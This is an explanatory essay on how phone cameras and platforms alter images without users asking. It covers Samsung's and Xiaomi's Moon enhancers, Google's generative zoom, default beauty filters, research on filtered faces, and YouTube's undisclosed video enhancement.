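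The Moon is also unusually easy for an AI enhancer to learn because it turns on its axis once per orbit, so it always shows Earth nearly the same face. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* adds that it has little visible depth and only one source of light. Apart from a slight wobble, only its phase and its tilt in the sky change from night to night. An enhancer trained on enough Moon pictures can therefore add craters the lens missed and put most of them in the right place, so someone who compares the photo with the sky will find little wrong with them.

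In 2019, critics accused Huawei of adding stored detail to pictures taken in the P30 Pro's Moon mode. Huawei denied replacing users' images. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) nonetheless stated as fact that Huawei's phones overlay an image file of the Moon.

Samsung has been suspected of adding detail to Moon pictures since at least 2021, though early tests seemed to clear the company. TechHQ's *Another moon conspiracy* recounts an attempt to provoke the effect with a clove of garlic and a table tennis ball against a black background. No craters appeared, but if the recogniser didn't classify the garlic as the Moon, the enhancer never ran and the garlic test showed nothing about what it does. 9to5Google summarises a 2021 test by the magazine Input Mag, which found that AI was crucial to the pictures but that the phone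 really was photographing the Moon.

### The blurred Moon

In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos ran a test with the Moon, a subject that the recogniser would detect. The user downloaded a sharp picture of it, shrank the picture to 170 by 170 pixels and applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. According to Wccftech's *Samsung’s Moon Shots Using The Company’s ‘Space Zoom’ Technology Are Fake*, the user then enlarged the result fourfold. If the Moon filled the small picture, each pixel covered about 20 kilometres of its surface, and the blur removed larger features as well. The user displayed the blurred picture on a computer screen and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The photograph showed craters and other detail that were not on the screen.

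The screen in this test didn't show the missing detail. Every frame the phone merged recorded the same blurred disc, so merging can't have produced the craters. Sharpening was a more innocent possible explanation, because blurring doesn't always erase fine detail completely, and strong sharpening can amplify the faint traces into something that looks like a crater.

Two follow-up tests make that explanation hard to defend. In one, ibreakphotos put two blurred Moons side by side on the screen, and the phone added detail to one and left the other blurred. Ordinary sharpening would have treated them alike, because both had the same blur and appeared in the same exposure. The result fits Samsung's description, quoted by PetaPixel, of a recogniser that marks the area of the Moon with a square box, and apparently it marked only one of the two.

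In the other test, ibreakphotos put a flat grey square over part of the blurred Moon and an identical square in the black sky beside it. In the photograph, the square on the Moon had a texture like the lunar surface, while the one in the sky was still flat. The phone can't have produced the texture by amplifying faint detail, because a flat square has none. Sensor noise can't explain it either, since it would have affected both squares. The phone added texture to one square because of its position, so the texture came from earlier pictures of the Moon.

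One person ran these experiments at home, but they have good controls, and anyone with the phone and a monitor could repeat them. They can't show whether a network draws the craters or software pastes in a stored picture. They also can't show how much of an ordinary Moon photograph is invented, because a phone pointed at the real Moon does record its dark plains and some of its largest craters.

### Samsung's account

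Within days, Samsung told PetaPixel that its software "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo" and that users could switch off the feature responsible, Scene Optimizer. In a longer explanation, updated in April 2024, Samsung said that its phones since the Galaxy S21 have been able to recognise the Moon in any phase from crescent to full, though not behind cloud. After recognising the Moon, the phone adjusts the brightness, then merges the frames and runs its "detail enhancement engine".

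This answers the accusation that Samsung pastes in a photograph, but the tests raised the broader accusation that the phone adds detail the camera did not capture. A network can store the Moon's appearance in the numbers it learns during training, without any image file. Samsung's denial can therefore be entirely true even if the grey square acquires craters. The word "enhancement" is harder to defend, since it implies that there was detail to enhance. Android Authority (2023) called the term "fishy". According to Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography*, Samsung insists that it only sharpens real detail, which is hard to reconcile with craters appearing on a square that had no detail.

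The explanation ends with a promise to reduce "any potential confusion" between photographing the real Moon and photographing a picture of it. That would improve the recogniser, but the enhancer could go on treating the real Moon exactly as before. If a phone ignored Moons on monitors, ibreakphotos's tests would stop producing craters, and outsiders would lose their best way of examining the enhancer.

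Samsung is more open about another change. In the early evening, the phone darkens the sky around the Moon so that the Moon stands out. This adds no detail, but anyone judging the time of day from the picture could get it wrong.

In the same month, another Reddit user posted a photograph of a distant building in which some windows seemed to have turned into Korean or Chinese characters. A translation tool found only gibberish in them. A neural network trained on pictures of text could plausibly make this mistake, but PetaPixel could not establish which camera features were on, so the photograph is only a hint that the problem extends beyond the Moon.

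### The eclipse of August 2026

In 2023, according to PetaPixel, Xiaomi kept its "Supermoon" mode separate from the main camera's zoom. A user who chose it was asking for a better Moon. By the eclipse of 12 August 2026, the Xiaomi 17 Ultra could switch to the mode by itself, and the camera applied the effect by default.

The French technology site Frandroid caught the failure in a comparison of four phones. PC Format's *Który smartfon zrobił najlepsze zdjęcie zaćmienia Słońca?* (2026) describes the test, though it relied on a machine translation of Frandroid's video and misnamed the Xiaomi as a 15 Ultra. The testers worked in Paris, where the eclipse was partial, with a tripod and a solar filter over the lenses. They left every phone in automatic mode and zoomed in far. They excluded the iPhone 17 Pro Max because its digital zoom stops at 40x, while the others reach 100x or 120x.

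The Xiaomi phone covered the visible part of the Sun with lunar texture. Notebookcheck's *Quite embarrassing for Leica* confirms that the other three phones, Google's Pixel 10 Pro XL, Oppo's Find X9 Ultra and Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra, did not. The Frandroid team's favourite picture also came from a phone with an AI-assisted camera, so AI processing did not in itself spoil the results.

Users' own pictures are better evidence of the cause, because some users changed a setting on the same phone and got a different result. Carlos Villasante, a Spanish user whose post Estimbre quotes in *Bad buzz pour Xiaomi* (2026), said the phone detected a bright sphere, went into Supermoon mode and invented the whole surface. The sphere was the Sun, and the real Moon was the dark shape covering part of it. With manual settings, the same phone took excellent pictures of the eclipse. Another user, in a post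 that Creative Bloq reproduces, reported that turning Supermoon off removed the fake Moon. A Reddit user's picture from a different model, the Xiaomi 17 Pro, showed craters.

The lens and sensor were capable of a good picture. The failure occurred because the recogniser misidentified the Sun as the Moon and sent the image to an enhancer meant for the Moon. The three phones that passed either had recognisers that avoided this error or had no Moon enhancer that could run in that mode. An eclipse can expose a Moon enhancer only when the recogniser makes this error, so passing the test doesn't show that a phone adds nothing to pictures of the actual Moon.

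Notebookcheck quoted no explanation from Xiaomi and hoped for a software update. The obvious fix, a recogniser that can tell the Sun from the Moon, would keep craters out of Sun pictures but leave invented ones in ordinary Moon pictures. People noticed the error this time because they know the Sun has no craters, but hardly anyone could spot a misplaced crater on the Moon.

### Generative zoom on Pixel phones

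Google announced the Pixel 11 series on the day of the eclipse. Its Pro models apply generative AI at long zoom to a much wider range of subjects than the Moon. The Moon enhancer's invented details are mostly accurate because there is only one Moon and its face is fixed, but a general model has no fixed subject to learn. AppleInsider made this objection to the Pixel 10 Pro's version, arguing that no database can predict the shape of a particular street sign or power line. A diffusion model can still produce a sharp picture without such a database by drawing a typical power line, which will look right but may have the wrong number of wires.

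On the Pixel 10 Pro, Google's Pro Res Zoom feature uses a generative model above 30 times zoom. Some phones come with the model installed, while on others the owner first has to download it through the camera settings. It then runs whenever the owner zooms in far enough. The Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL also have the feature, but the ordinary Pixel 11 stops at 30 times and doesn't have the generative version, according to Android Authority's *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?* (2026).

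Google confirmed to Android Authority that the Pixel 10 Pro's diffusion model would not process people in a scene. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found the same on the newer phone, which sharpened a dog but left humans alone. The restriction is sensible because generated detail can easily change a gaze or a mouth. However, it depends on software recognising people, which is hard when a distant figure is only a few dozen pixels. It can also leave people less sharp than their surroundings. Google suggests using the zoom at a school play, where the scenery might come out sharper than the children beyond 30x.

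Google has set no such limit for writing. PetaPixel reports that when text is too small to read, the Pixel 11 Pro fills the space with nonsense shapes. These are ugly but fairly safe, because a viewer can see that something has gone wrong. The risk of a legible but wrong letter is probably greatest when text is barely readable, because the model then has enough detail to form a real character. Google recommends the zoom for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, according to *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*. For most of these subjects, nobody will rely on the exact position of a feather or a leaf.

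### What the second file contains

Above 30 times zoom, a Pixel 10 Pro saves two pictures each time the user presses the shutter. Google's *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet* describes one as "enhanced with generative AI" and the other as "enhanced without generative AI". The second has still gone through the phone's usual processing, so it isn't a record of what the sensor measured, although Android Authority called it the original, unprocessed photo. It is still the most useful safeguard on any of these phones, because the owner can compare it with the first picture to see what the diffusion model contributed. Google also marks the generated version in its Content Credentials, the signed record attached to the file.

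Reviewers have used such comparisons to check individual details. An Android Authority reviewer photographed a distant hotel in Phoenix and found that a stain on the wall kept its shape and colour in the generated version. The reviewer also thought the Moon's pattern had survived. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos with the Pixel 10* used a stricter test, comparing the phone's photo of the Moon with one from a smart telescope. Many of the craters looked convincing but were "not entirely accurate".

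The two verdicts on the Moon are compatible. The pattern visible to the naked eye consists of large dark plains, which the phone's lens can resolve, so the model can base that part of the enhanced picture on what the camera recorded. Most craters are too small for the lens to resolve, so the model has to supply them. The stain on the hotel was also visible in the plainer file, so the camera recorded it, as it did the dark plains. Comparing the two files can show that the model preserved what the camera recorded, but checking what the model added requires a better instrument or looking at the hotel in person.

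Opinions of the feature as a whole vary accordingly. Droid Life found that the model had only cleaned up the picture in most of its samples, but still leaned towards not counting the results as real photos. Android Authority described the output as effectively a generated picture based on a real scene. Both descriptions can be right, because the share of invented detail grows as the subject gets smaller in the frame. The model has far more real detail to work from with a church at 35 times zoom than with a bird at 120 times.

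Buyers will understand the feature differently depending on which Google page they read. The page on how the zoom works mentions generative AI. The launch announcement by Boone and Rathi credits the 120-times zoom to a new chip and "our latest imaging models", and doesn't use the word "generative". Another page has the phrase "optical-quality details from far away". "Optical quality" ordinarily refers to detail resolved by a lens, but at 120 times zoom much of the detail does not come from the lens.

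### Faces from different moments

Phones can also combine details of people captured at different moments. When a Pixel 10 detects a group photo, its Auto Best Take feature examines up to 150 frames captured over several seconds for one in which everybody looks good. According to Google, if there isn't one, the phone automatically blends several frames into a single picture.

The camera recorded every face in the blended picture, so the faces are not invented in the sense used for craters and letters. But the picture can show two people smiling at the same moment when they never did. This is usually harmless in a family album, and often welcome. It would matter to someone who wanted to know how one person reacted to what another had just done, and no flaw in either face would alert them.

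### Edits that a user requests

Google Photos has a tool, Zoom Enhance, that also sharpens part of a picture, but only on request. The owner opens a finished photo, selects an area and taps a button. They can hold a finger on the picture to compare it with the original, and the tool saves the result as a copy. An invented letter is as wrong in that copy as in a zoom photo, but the owner has seen the blurred version and asked for a sharper one, so they have a reason to distrust the letter.

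Software sometimes does more than the user requested. When Spatial Reframe, Apple's perspective tool in iOS 27, shifts the viewpoint of a photo, it exposes areas that a person or a pillar had hidden from the camera, and it has to invent what was there. In a photo of a crowded street, it could plausibly fill the gap with a stranger who was never there, although the user asked only for a different angle. Unlike the eclipse photographers, who had asked only for a photograph, this user knows that the picture has changed and so has a reason to check the background before sending it.

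## Beautification that is switched on by default

Google does not use the Pixel's generative long-zoom model on people, but plenty of other software routinely alters faces. Beautification means automatically changing a face or body to make it more attractive, such as by smoothing skin or narrowing a jaw. One might expect people to notice these changes at once, since they know their own faces.

Strong noise removal also smooths skin, but it smooths a woollen jumper or a brick wall too. Beautifying software identifies the skin first and treats it separately. *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics* (Buerling, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that this type of filter blends neighbouring pixels on the skin but leaves the eyes and mouth unchanged, which makes the skin look even and the face softer.

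A version of the grey-square test that exposed Samsung's Moon enhancer might distinguish beautification from noise removal. Someone could stick finely textured tape on their cheek and on the wall beside them, in the same light and at the same distance from the camera. Noise removal should soften both pieces equally. If only the piece on the cheek looks smoother, the camera is treating faces differently from walls. If both stay sharp, the test is largely inconclusive, because the software may have classified the tape as something other than skin.

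Filters that users choose are different from beautification that is on by default. Snapchat had introduced its "Lenses" by 2015, and MIT Technology Review's *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves* (2021) describes a TikTok setting called "Enhance" that lets users turn on a standard beautification.

### How a face filter works

A conventional face filter runs in five steps. On live video, including video calls, it repeats them for every frame.

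First, a small network finds the face and places points, called landmarks, on set features such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the jaw. The software then joins these points into a mesh of triangles that moves with the face.

The third step changes the shape. To narrow a jaw, the software shifts the jaw points towards the middle of the face, and the pixels follow. A point $p$ inside a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ is a weighted mix of the three corners, and it keeps the same weights when the corners move to $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$:

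$$p = \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma c \quad\longrightarrow\quad p' = \alpha a' + \beta b' + \gamma c', \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

If corner $a$ moves six pixels and the other corners stay fixed, a point with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves three pixels and a point on the opposite edge doesn't move, so the face bends without tearing.

The fourth step smooths the skin, and may also whiten the teeth or lighten the circles under the eyes. Finally, the software blends the retouched pixels $F$ with the original pixels $I$:

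$$\text{output} = (1 - s\,m)\,I + s\,m\,F$$

The mask $m$ falls from 1 in the middle of the cheek to 0 at the edge of the skin, which hides the join. A slider controls the strength $s$. When the filter changes the shape of a face, the slider scales how far the mesh moves, because blending the original image with the reshaped one would show both outlines of the jaw. A filter that is on by default is the same software with $s$ preset above zero.

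Default beautification invents little. When it reshapes jaws, a person with a wider jaw still gets a wider jaw in the picture, so the jaw passes the test of scene dependence even though the picture is misleading. Smoothing removes that dependence, so a face with a faint scar and the same face without one can come out identical.

Newer filters don't necessarily rely on facial landmarks. Bold Glamour, which TikTok released in early 2023, thins noses, sculpts chins and raises cheeks, according to OPB's *Does the ‘Bold Glamour’ filter push unrealistic beauty standards?* (2023). TikTok hasn't explained how the filter does this. The newsletter The Peak reported that the effect stays in place when a hand passes in front of the face, which usually disrupts filters that depend on landmarks.

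### TikTok and the jawlines

In May 2021, that weakness gave some TikTok users evidence that the app's camera was changing their faces although they had chosen no filter. One said that it had altered her jawline and made her look more "feminine". They found no way to turn the effect off. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), summarising an MIT Technology Review investigation, says that the problem affected only Android phones.

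Users exposed the effect by covering part of the face. When the software could no longer detect the facial landmarks, it had no mesh to bend, and the real jaw reappeared. Dazed described a series of videos in which people passed a hand over their faces. Some saw no change, while others were surprised to find that the camera had been altering them. This is a good test because it compares the same face in the same light a moment apart, so lighting can't explain a jaw that widens whenever a hand crosses it. Seeing no change proves less. Bold Glamour reportedly keeps working when a hand covers part of the face, so the test could miss a newer filter.

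The effect seems to have stopped two days after MIT Technology Review contacted TikTok. The company called it a temporary glitch and gave neither a cause nor the number of people affected. A glitch can only explain when or for whom the feature ran, because someone had to build the code that finds a jaw and narrows it. TikTok didn't say whether it was testing the feature or meant it for another market.

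The AI ethics report raised the unproven suspicion that default beautification, a practice common in China, had spread to the rest of the world. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *TikTok Added Beauty Filters to Videos Without Telling Users* reports that Amy Niu, a doctoral researcher there, said the cameras in WeChat and in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, beautify by default. Where popular apps all do this, many users presumably expect it, so they may be more aware of the alteration than a relative abroad who receives the picture.

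In 2023 Charlotte Palermino, a beauty entrepreneur, made a similar complaint about retouching that TikTok applied by default. Daily Dot reported that after she updated the app, its front camera smoothed her skin, whitened her teeth and reduced the dark circles under her eyes. "I am not opting in," she said in a video. She was able to turn the retouching off in the settings, according to PetaPixel's *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App’s Camera* (2023). Samsung's Scene Optimiser can also be turned off, but Palermino's case shows why a switch may not be enough. She says she never uses filters in her videos because she sells beauty products. If she had not noticed the retouching, her customers would have credited her smooth skin to those products.

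Generative editing tools can also beautify faces without being asked. Marie Claire UK's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* describes how the writer's boyfriend uploaded a photo of her to an AI platform to add a dalmatian on a lead. The platform added the dog and also "enhanced" her face.

### The iPhone XS and the question of intent

The iPhone XS is a much less clear case of beautification. In autumn 2018, owners complained that its front camera smoothed their skin, in a dispute that became known as "Beautygate". Apple has always denied using beautification filters. The Loop's *iOS 12.1 will improve selfie quality on the iPhone XS and XR* (2018) quotes The Verge as saying that the effect was "definitely there", whatever its cause.

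Some experts first blamed noise removal in dim light, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Admits iPhone ‘Beautygate’ is a Camera Bug* (2018). Apple then told The Verge that the fault was in Smart HDR, a new feature that merged frames with different exposure times. For selfies, it sometimes used a longer exposure as the base frame. A long exposure blurs when the hand or face moves, and the front camera had no optical stabilisation to counter this, 9to5Mac reported. Apple promised that iOS 12.1 would use a sharper base frame.

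Outside observations mostly support this explanation. TechCentral.ie pointed out that it accounts for why the smoothing varied from one test to the next, as motion blur would, and why the older iPhone X, which lacked Smart HDR, didn't show it. MacRumors' *Apple Planning to Fix 'BeautyGate' Skin-Smoothing Camera Effect in iOS 12.1 Update* (2018) noted that the smoothing covered the whole image, not just the skin. AppleInsider's *How Apple addressed the 'beautygate' effect in iOS 12.1* found some extra noise after the update, as expected from a shorter exposure. AppleInsider also thought that Apple had made the pictures less warm. Choosing a different frame doesn't obviously do that, so colour tuning may have contributed to the flattering look.

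If Apple's account is right, the iPhone XS smoothed skin unintentionally, so it wasn't beautifying faces. It still silently altered them by removing pores, and a viewer who takes the smooth skin for real is mistaken whether or not anyone intended the effect.

Intent helps predict what a company will do next. Apple considered the smoothing a fault and removed it, whereas a company that sees smoothing as a selling point will refine it. Intent also affects whose appearance changes most. Motion blur depends on movement and light, while a beauty filter pushes every face towards the same ideal.

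Intent is hard to use as a test because outsiders can't observe it, though they can sometimes infer it from the kind of change. A narrowed jaw suggests intent, for example, because noise removal can't produce one. Smoothing alone is more ambiguous. Noise removal can blur a cheek by accident, and a manufacturer that finds customers like the look of heavy noise removal can leave it strong without writing a beauty filter.

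This ambiguity is one reason it is unclear which phones of 2025 and 2026 retouch selfies by default. Google announced in 2020 that it would leave face retouching off by default on new Pixel phones. On other phones, the maker's colour tables may still adjust skin when the beauty slider is at zero, so buyers in different regions can get different renderings of the same face.

### Lighter skin and a narrower range of faces

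Researchers have mostly measured the effects of filters that users choose. The results still show what a default filter could do, since the same software can also be switched on by default.

*Filters of Identity* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) reports that Bold Glamour lightened skin, filled out lips, shrank noses and enlarged eyes. The filter classifies each face as male or female and applies different changes accordingly, and users cannot correct the classification. It misclassified some racial groups more often than others, especially Black women, and a woman classified as male gets the changes designed for men. The Peak reported that Bold Glamour tans the skin, not lightens it. Both reports could be right if the filter moves all faces towards one skin tone, darkening the palest and lightening the rest.

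The preference for light skin is far older than beauty filters. MIT Technology Review's *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* (2021) traces it through the Indian caste system, Chinese ideas of nobility and American slavery. A default filter can lighten the skin of people who don't share that preference and didn't ask for the change.

Filters also make people look more alike. *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) describes a collection of faces of varied race, age and gender, each run through eight popular Instagram filters. The filtered faces resembled one another more than the originals did, yet face-recognition software identified them just as well. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework* (2025) found that a filter's effect on recognition depends mainly on how much it changes the geometry of the face. Filters in the Chinese apps Meitu and Pitu mostly added make-up or shifted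 colours and had little effect, while the humorous filters on Instagram and Snapchat had the largest. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese beauty apps reshape faces most, although it doesn't cover the default cameras in WeChat and Douyin. Because software can still recognise many filtered faces, a successful match doesn't show that a portrait is unretouched.

### Whether people notice changes to their own faces

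Several experiments suggest that people can overlook a flattering change to their own face, although none tested a hidden default in a camera app. In a study published in 2008, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch photographed students and, two to four weeks later, asked them to find their real face among eleven images. The other images blended the student's face to varying degrees with a very attractive composite or with faces affected by a craniofacial syndrome, according to Scientific American's *Think You're Good-Looking?* The students tended to choose a version more attractive than the real one.

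Viewing time seems to affect whether people accept an altered face as their own. Cazzato, Ellis and Makris (2024), in *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*, blended the faces of 30 young women with those of strangers who had had lip or cheek fillers. The women leaned towards accepting the blends as themselves when they had half a second to look, but their answers shifted towards the stranger when they had two seconds. People often glance at a selfie only briefly before sending it, which would make them more likely to accept a filtered face as their own.

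Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Attractiveness Evaluation and Identity of Self-face*, measured how far a face can change before people stop accepting it as their own. They gradually transformed photographs of 60 Chinese students towards an average of ten attractive women's faces, or ten attractive men's. When the sequence began with the real face and became more feminine, both sexes accepted it until it was nearly 60% transformed. When the sequence ran in reverse, they didn't accept the face until it was only about 35% transformed. Users might therefore miss a filter that strengthens gradually but notice one applied suddenly. When asked to choose the most attractive version of themselves from the feminine sequence, the students picked one a little over 25% transformed, well within the range they accepted as their own face.

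Somewhat reassuringly, the students in the same study accepted a narrower range of changes overall to their own faces than to strangers'. Buerling and colleagues also summarise a 2021 experiment by Fribourg and colleagues, in which people watched themselves live through a phone while filters altered features such as eye size and face size. Even slight distortions often made their faces look less familiar and less attractive to them. A live view lets people compare what they see with how their face feels as it moves, whereas Li's students saw cropped black-and-white stills.

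### Effects on self-image

Evidence on how filters affect self-image comes almost entirely from people who knew about the filter. Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, screened 517 records and found eight eligible studies of people and their digitally altered selves or avatars. Only one was a simple randomised experiment, in which seeing oneself through a slimming filter prompted more social comparison than seeing another person through one. This suggests that an idealised image affects people more when it is their own. But according to the review, both groups saw a filter, so the experiment can't show the effect of turning one's own filter on or off.

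In the surveys the review covers, how users felt about themselves varied with the purpose of the filter. In one survey of 536 users, those who used filters to present an ideal self reported lower self-acceptance, while those who used them to look like themselves, or like something else entirely, reported slightly higher self-acceptance. In another study, using filters that enhanced appearance was associated with greater body dissatisfaction, but using "goofy" filters was not.

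These correlations can't separate the effect of a filter from the reasons people choose it. A 2026 study, *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, found associations over time in both directions, so anxiety may lead people to use filters, and filters may increase anxiety. A default filter would help researchers separate the two, because it also reaches people who would never have chosen it. TikTok's glitch was close to a natural experiment because it exposed Android users but not iPhone users, but the company didn't even disclose how many people were affected.

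An unnoticed filter could do more or less harm than one the user chose. Someone who mistakes the smoothed face for their own sees no difference to worry about until they look in a mirror, but they also have no reason to discount what the camera shows. The Marie Claire UK writer at first laughed off the edited picture, then began to see herself differently. Hers is only one account, and she had noticed the edit.

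Another worry is that constant exposure to smoothed faces changes what people see as a normal face. Buerling and colleagues tested a short-term version of this. In their first experiment, 48 people looked for a few seconds at a time at celebrities' faces that were heavily blurred, heavily sharpened or unaltered. They then saw two versions of a face, one slightly altered, and had to pick the original. People who had seen blurred faces shifted towards blurred choices compared with those who had seen unaltered ones, but they still chose a slightly blurred face over the original only 17% of the time. Seeing sharpened faces produced no significant shift.

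Later experiments weakened the case for a lasting change. The blur effect also appeared when the faces were upside down, which suggests that it is a general effect of vision rather than one specific to faces. It appeared after a five-minute break but not after three seconds, which is hard to explain. Buerling and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial evidence that memory for faces stores the filtered look. An hour in a laboratory can't rule out an effect from years on social media, but these results don't support one.

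### How strangers judge a face they don't know is filtered

The best evidence on unnoticed beautification is about people who view the photos. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran photographs of 462 people through a beauty filter from a selfie app with more than 500 million downloads. They then asked 2,748 people to rate ten faces each on scales from 1 to 7. Half of the faces each person saw were filtered, nobody saw the same individual twice, and the instructions didn't mention filters.

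Average attractiveness rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and none of the 462 people scored lower with the filter. Ratings of four other traits also rose. The averages and fitted lines in the paper imply gains of roughly half a point for intelligence, a third of a point for trustworthiness, and three quarters of a point each for sociability and happiness. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect. Because each person was rated both with and without the filter, the gains can't come from real differences between attractive and unattractive people.

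Women gained more in attractiveness than men, but raters judged them less intelligent than men, particularly with the filter on. The paper also reports that male raters found women less intelligent after filtering than before. That claim is less secure because it comes from models that rescaled the ratings of filtered and unfiltered faces separately, and the paper warns against comparing the two scales directly.

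The raters were mostly white and lived in Britain or the United States, and they had only still photographs of neutral faces to judge by. In ordinary life people also hear a voice or read a message, which probably weakens the effect.

Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters might even reduce the bias. Each extra point of attractiveness went with 0.30 more points of perceived intelligence among unfiltered faces, but only 0.12 among filtered ones. If every camera beautified everyone, differences in looks would therefore affect judgments of intelligence less. But defaults differ between apps and phones, so one applicant's camera may add half a point of apparent intelligence while another's adds nothing, and the person comparing their photographs has no way of knowing.

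## Enhancement and upscaling after the picture leaves the camera

A video platform may process a picture again after it is uploaded, so someone who turns off every filter on their phone can still appear online with smoother skin than they have. This happened in 2025 to Rick Beato, a musician with about five million YouTube subscribers, in a clip from one of his interviews. He told the BBC that "the closer I looked it almost seemed like I was wearing makeup" (quoted in Schonauer, 2025, *State of the Art*).

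### How enhancement differs from compression

YouTube normally resizes and compresses the videos it receives, as Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) points out. Ordinary resizing uses a fixed formula to calculate each new pixel from its neighbours, and compression discards fine variation that viewers are unlikely to miss. Neither process adds detail, and when they go wrong they leave blocks or smears that most viewers recognise as signs of a poor copy.

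Companies enhance a picture to make it look better than the file they received, for example by removing noise, sharpening edges or changing colours. Upscaling is a form of enhancement that produces more pixels than the source has. Software that adds detail at this stage has to estimate it, as a phone's zoom does, but with less information, because the platform receives only a video that the phone has already cleaned, sharpened and compressed.

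Publishers altered pictures long before they had neural networks. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, recalls that British GQ narrowed Kate Winslet's waist on its cover in 2003 without her consent. Somebody at the magazine chose to retouch that one picture, and Winslet could see the result on any newsstand. But a platform can process huge numbers of videos automatically, and creators have little reason to rewatch their own work once it is online.

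### The YouTube Shorts experiment

In June 2025, creators began complaining on Reddit about the look of some Shorts, YouTube's short-form videos, according to NBC News' *YouTube addresses creators' concerns that it secretly used AI*. Faces and hair looked too neat to belong to real people. One Reddit user described "smeary" clips that seemed to have an oil-paint effect, according to Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025). PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025), summarising a BBC report, adds that wrinkles in clothes looked sharper and ears sometimes warped. Most of the changes were hard to spot without a side-by-side comparison.

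The processing removed an effect that was central to one creator's work. Mr. Bravo, a multimedia artist, runs his videos through a VCR to give them a grainy, washed-out 1980s look. The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) quotes his complaint that the processed videos looked "completely different to what was originally uploaded".

On 14 August the musician Rhett Shull, a friend of Beato's, posted a video comparing clips on Shorts with the same clips on Instagram. It had more than 690,000 views when Digital Camera World published *YouTube admits to applying AI processing* (2025). Shull said that YouTube had altered Shorts from his own channel, Beato's and several other large ones. Instagram also compresses video, so some of the difference could have come from Instagram. The uploaded file is a better reference, and creators usually still have it. They can therefore check for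 changes more easily than most people whose pictures a company alters, since a photographer can rarely go back and compare a photo with the scene.

On 20 August YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, wrote on X: "No GenAI, no upscaling." Ritchie said the company was running an experiment on "select" Shorts, using "traditional machine learning technology to unblur, denoise, and improve clarity in videos". A spokesperson, Allison Toh, told The Atlantic much the same. The magazine could not establish whether all viewers saw the altered versions or only some. Koskie points out that YouTube had not told creators or viewers about the processing before Ritchie's post, and Android Authority reported that creators had no way to switch it off. If the complaints from June were about the same experiment, it had been running undisclosed for about two months.

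Some creators asked for the processing to be opt-in. On 26 August Ritchie wrote instead that YouTube was "working on an opt-out", according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025).

### What became of the opt-out

By the time YouTube added the opt-out, enhancement had become a standing feature of the site. Manual do Usuário's *How to disable AI “improvements” in YouTube videos* reported that what had looked like a test was now official. According to YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements*, the company may automatically adjust a video's brightness or colour, make it clearer and sharper, or raise its resolution, though it doesn't do so to every video. To opt out, a creator has to sign in to YouTube Studio on a computer, open the channel's advanced settings and uncheck "Let YouTube enhance visual quality".

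The box covers the whole channel and every kind of visual enhancement, so a creator can't accept a higher resolution and refuse changed colours. It applies only to future uploads. YouTube doesn't mention Shorts in these instructions, but the box probably covers them, because the phrase "clarity and sharpness" is very close to Ritchie's description of the experiment.

A creator also has to find out that the opt-out box exists. YouTube's *Creator updates*, a running list of changes from July 2025 to spring 2026, has no entry for it, though it includes changes as minor as the new position of the Remix button.

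### Super resolution

On 29 October 2025, ten weeks after Ritchie wrote "no upscaling", YouTube announced that it would upscale videos automatically. The two statements are consistent, because the Shorts experiment could sharpen frames without adding pixels. The feature, called Super resolution, starts with videos uploaded below 1080p, and the company plans to extend it to 4K. YouTube's announcement, *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, gives a commercial reason, which is that the number of channels earning at least $100,000 a year from television viewing had risen by more than 45%. The feature also applies on the web and on phones, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025).

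In an example from Android Authority, a video uploaded at 480p also gets 720p and 1080p versions. A widescreen 480p frame has about 410,000 pixels and a 1080p frame has about 2.1 million, so the 1080p version has about five times as many pixels as the upload.

YouTube disclosed this change much better than the Shorts experiment. It announced the feature in advance, keeps the original file, and labels the upscaled versions "Super resolution" in the player's quality menu, where viewers can choose the original resolution instead. But viewers who never open that menu won't see the label. YouTube also describes no such label or switch for changes to clarity, sharpness and colour, the kind of change that caused the original complaints. Only the creator can turn those off.

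YouTube also promised creators "complete control over their library". The box in Studio doesn't affect videos they have already uploaded, but Bloomberg's description suggests that the feature covers those videos as well as new ones. YouTube can keep its promise for existing videos only if it provides some other control.

### "Similar to what a modern smartphone does"

Ritchie compared the Shorts experiment to what modern smartphones do when recording video. The comparison is plausible as a description of the technique, since phones also remove noise and sharpen.

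TechRadar replied that a phone processes the picture before the user sees it, while these creators had already approved and uploaded their videos when YouTube changed them. That isn't true of every phone, since some show one version in the viewfinder and save another, but the owner can still look at the saved file before deciding whether to post it. YouTube's creators had no chance to reject the version that was published under their names.

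According to Digital Watch's *YouTube under fire for AI video edits without creator consent*, creators also argued that phone users know about the enhancement, whereas YouTube's users did not. This argument is much less convincing, because many phone users don't know, including at least some of those whose phones added craters to photos of the Sun.

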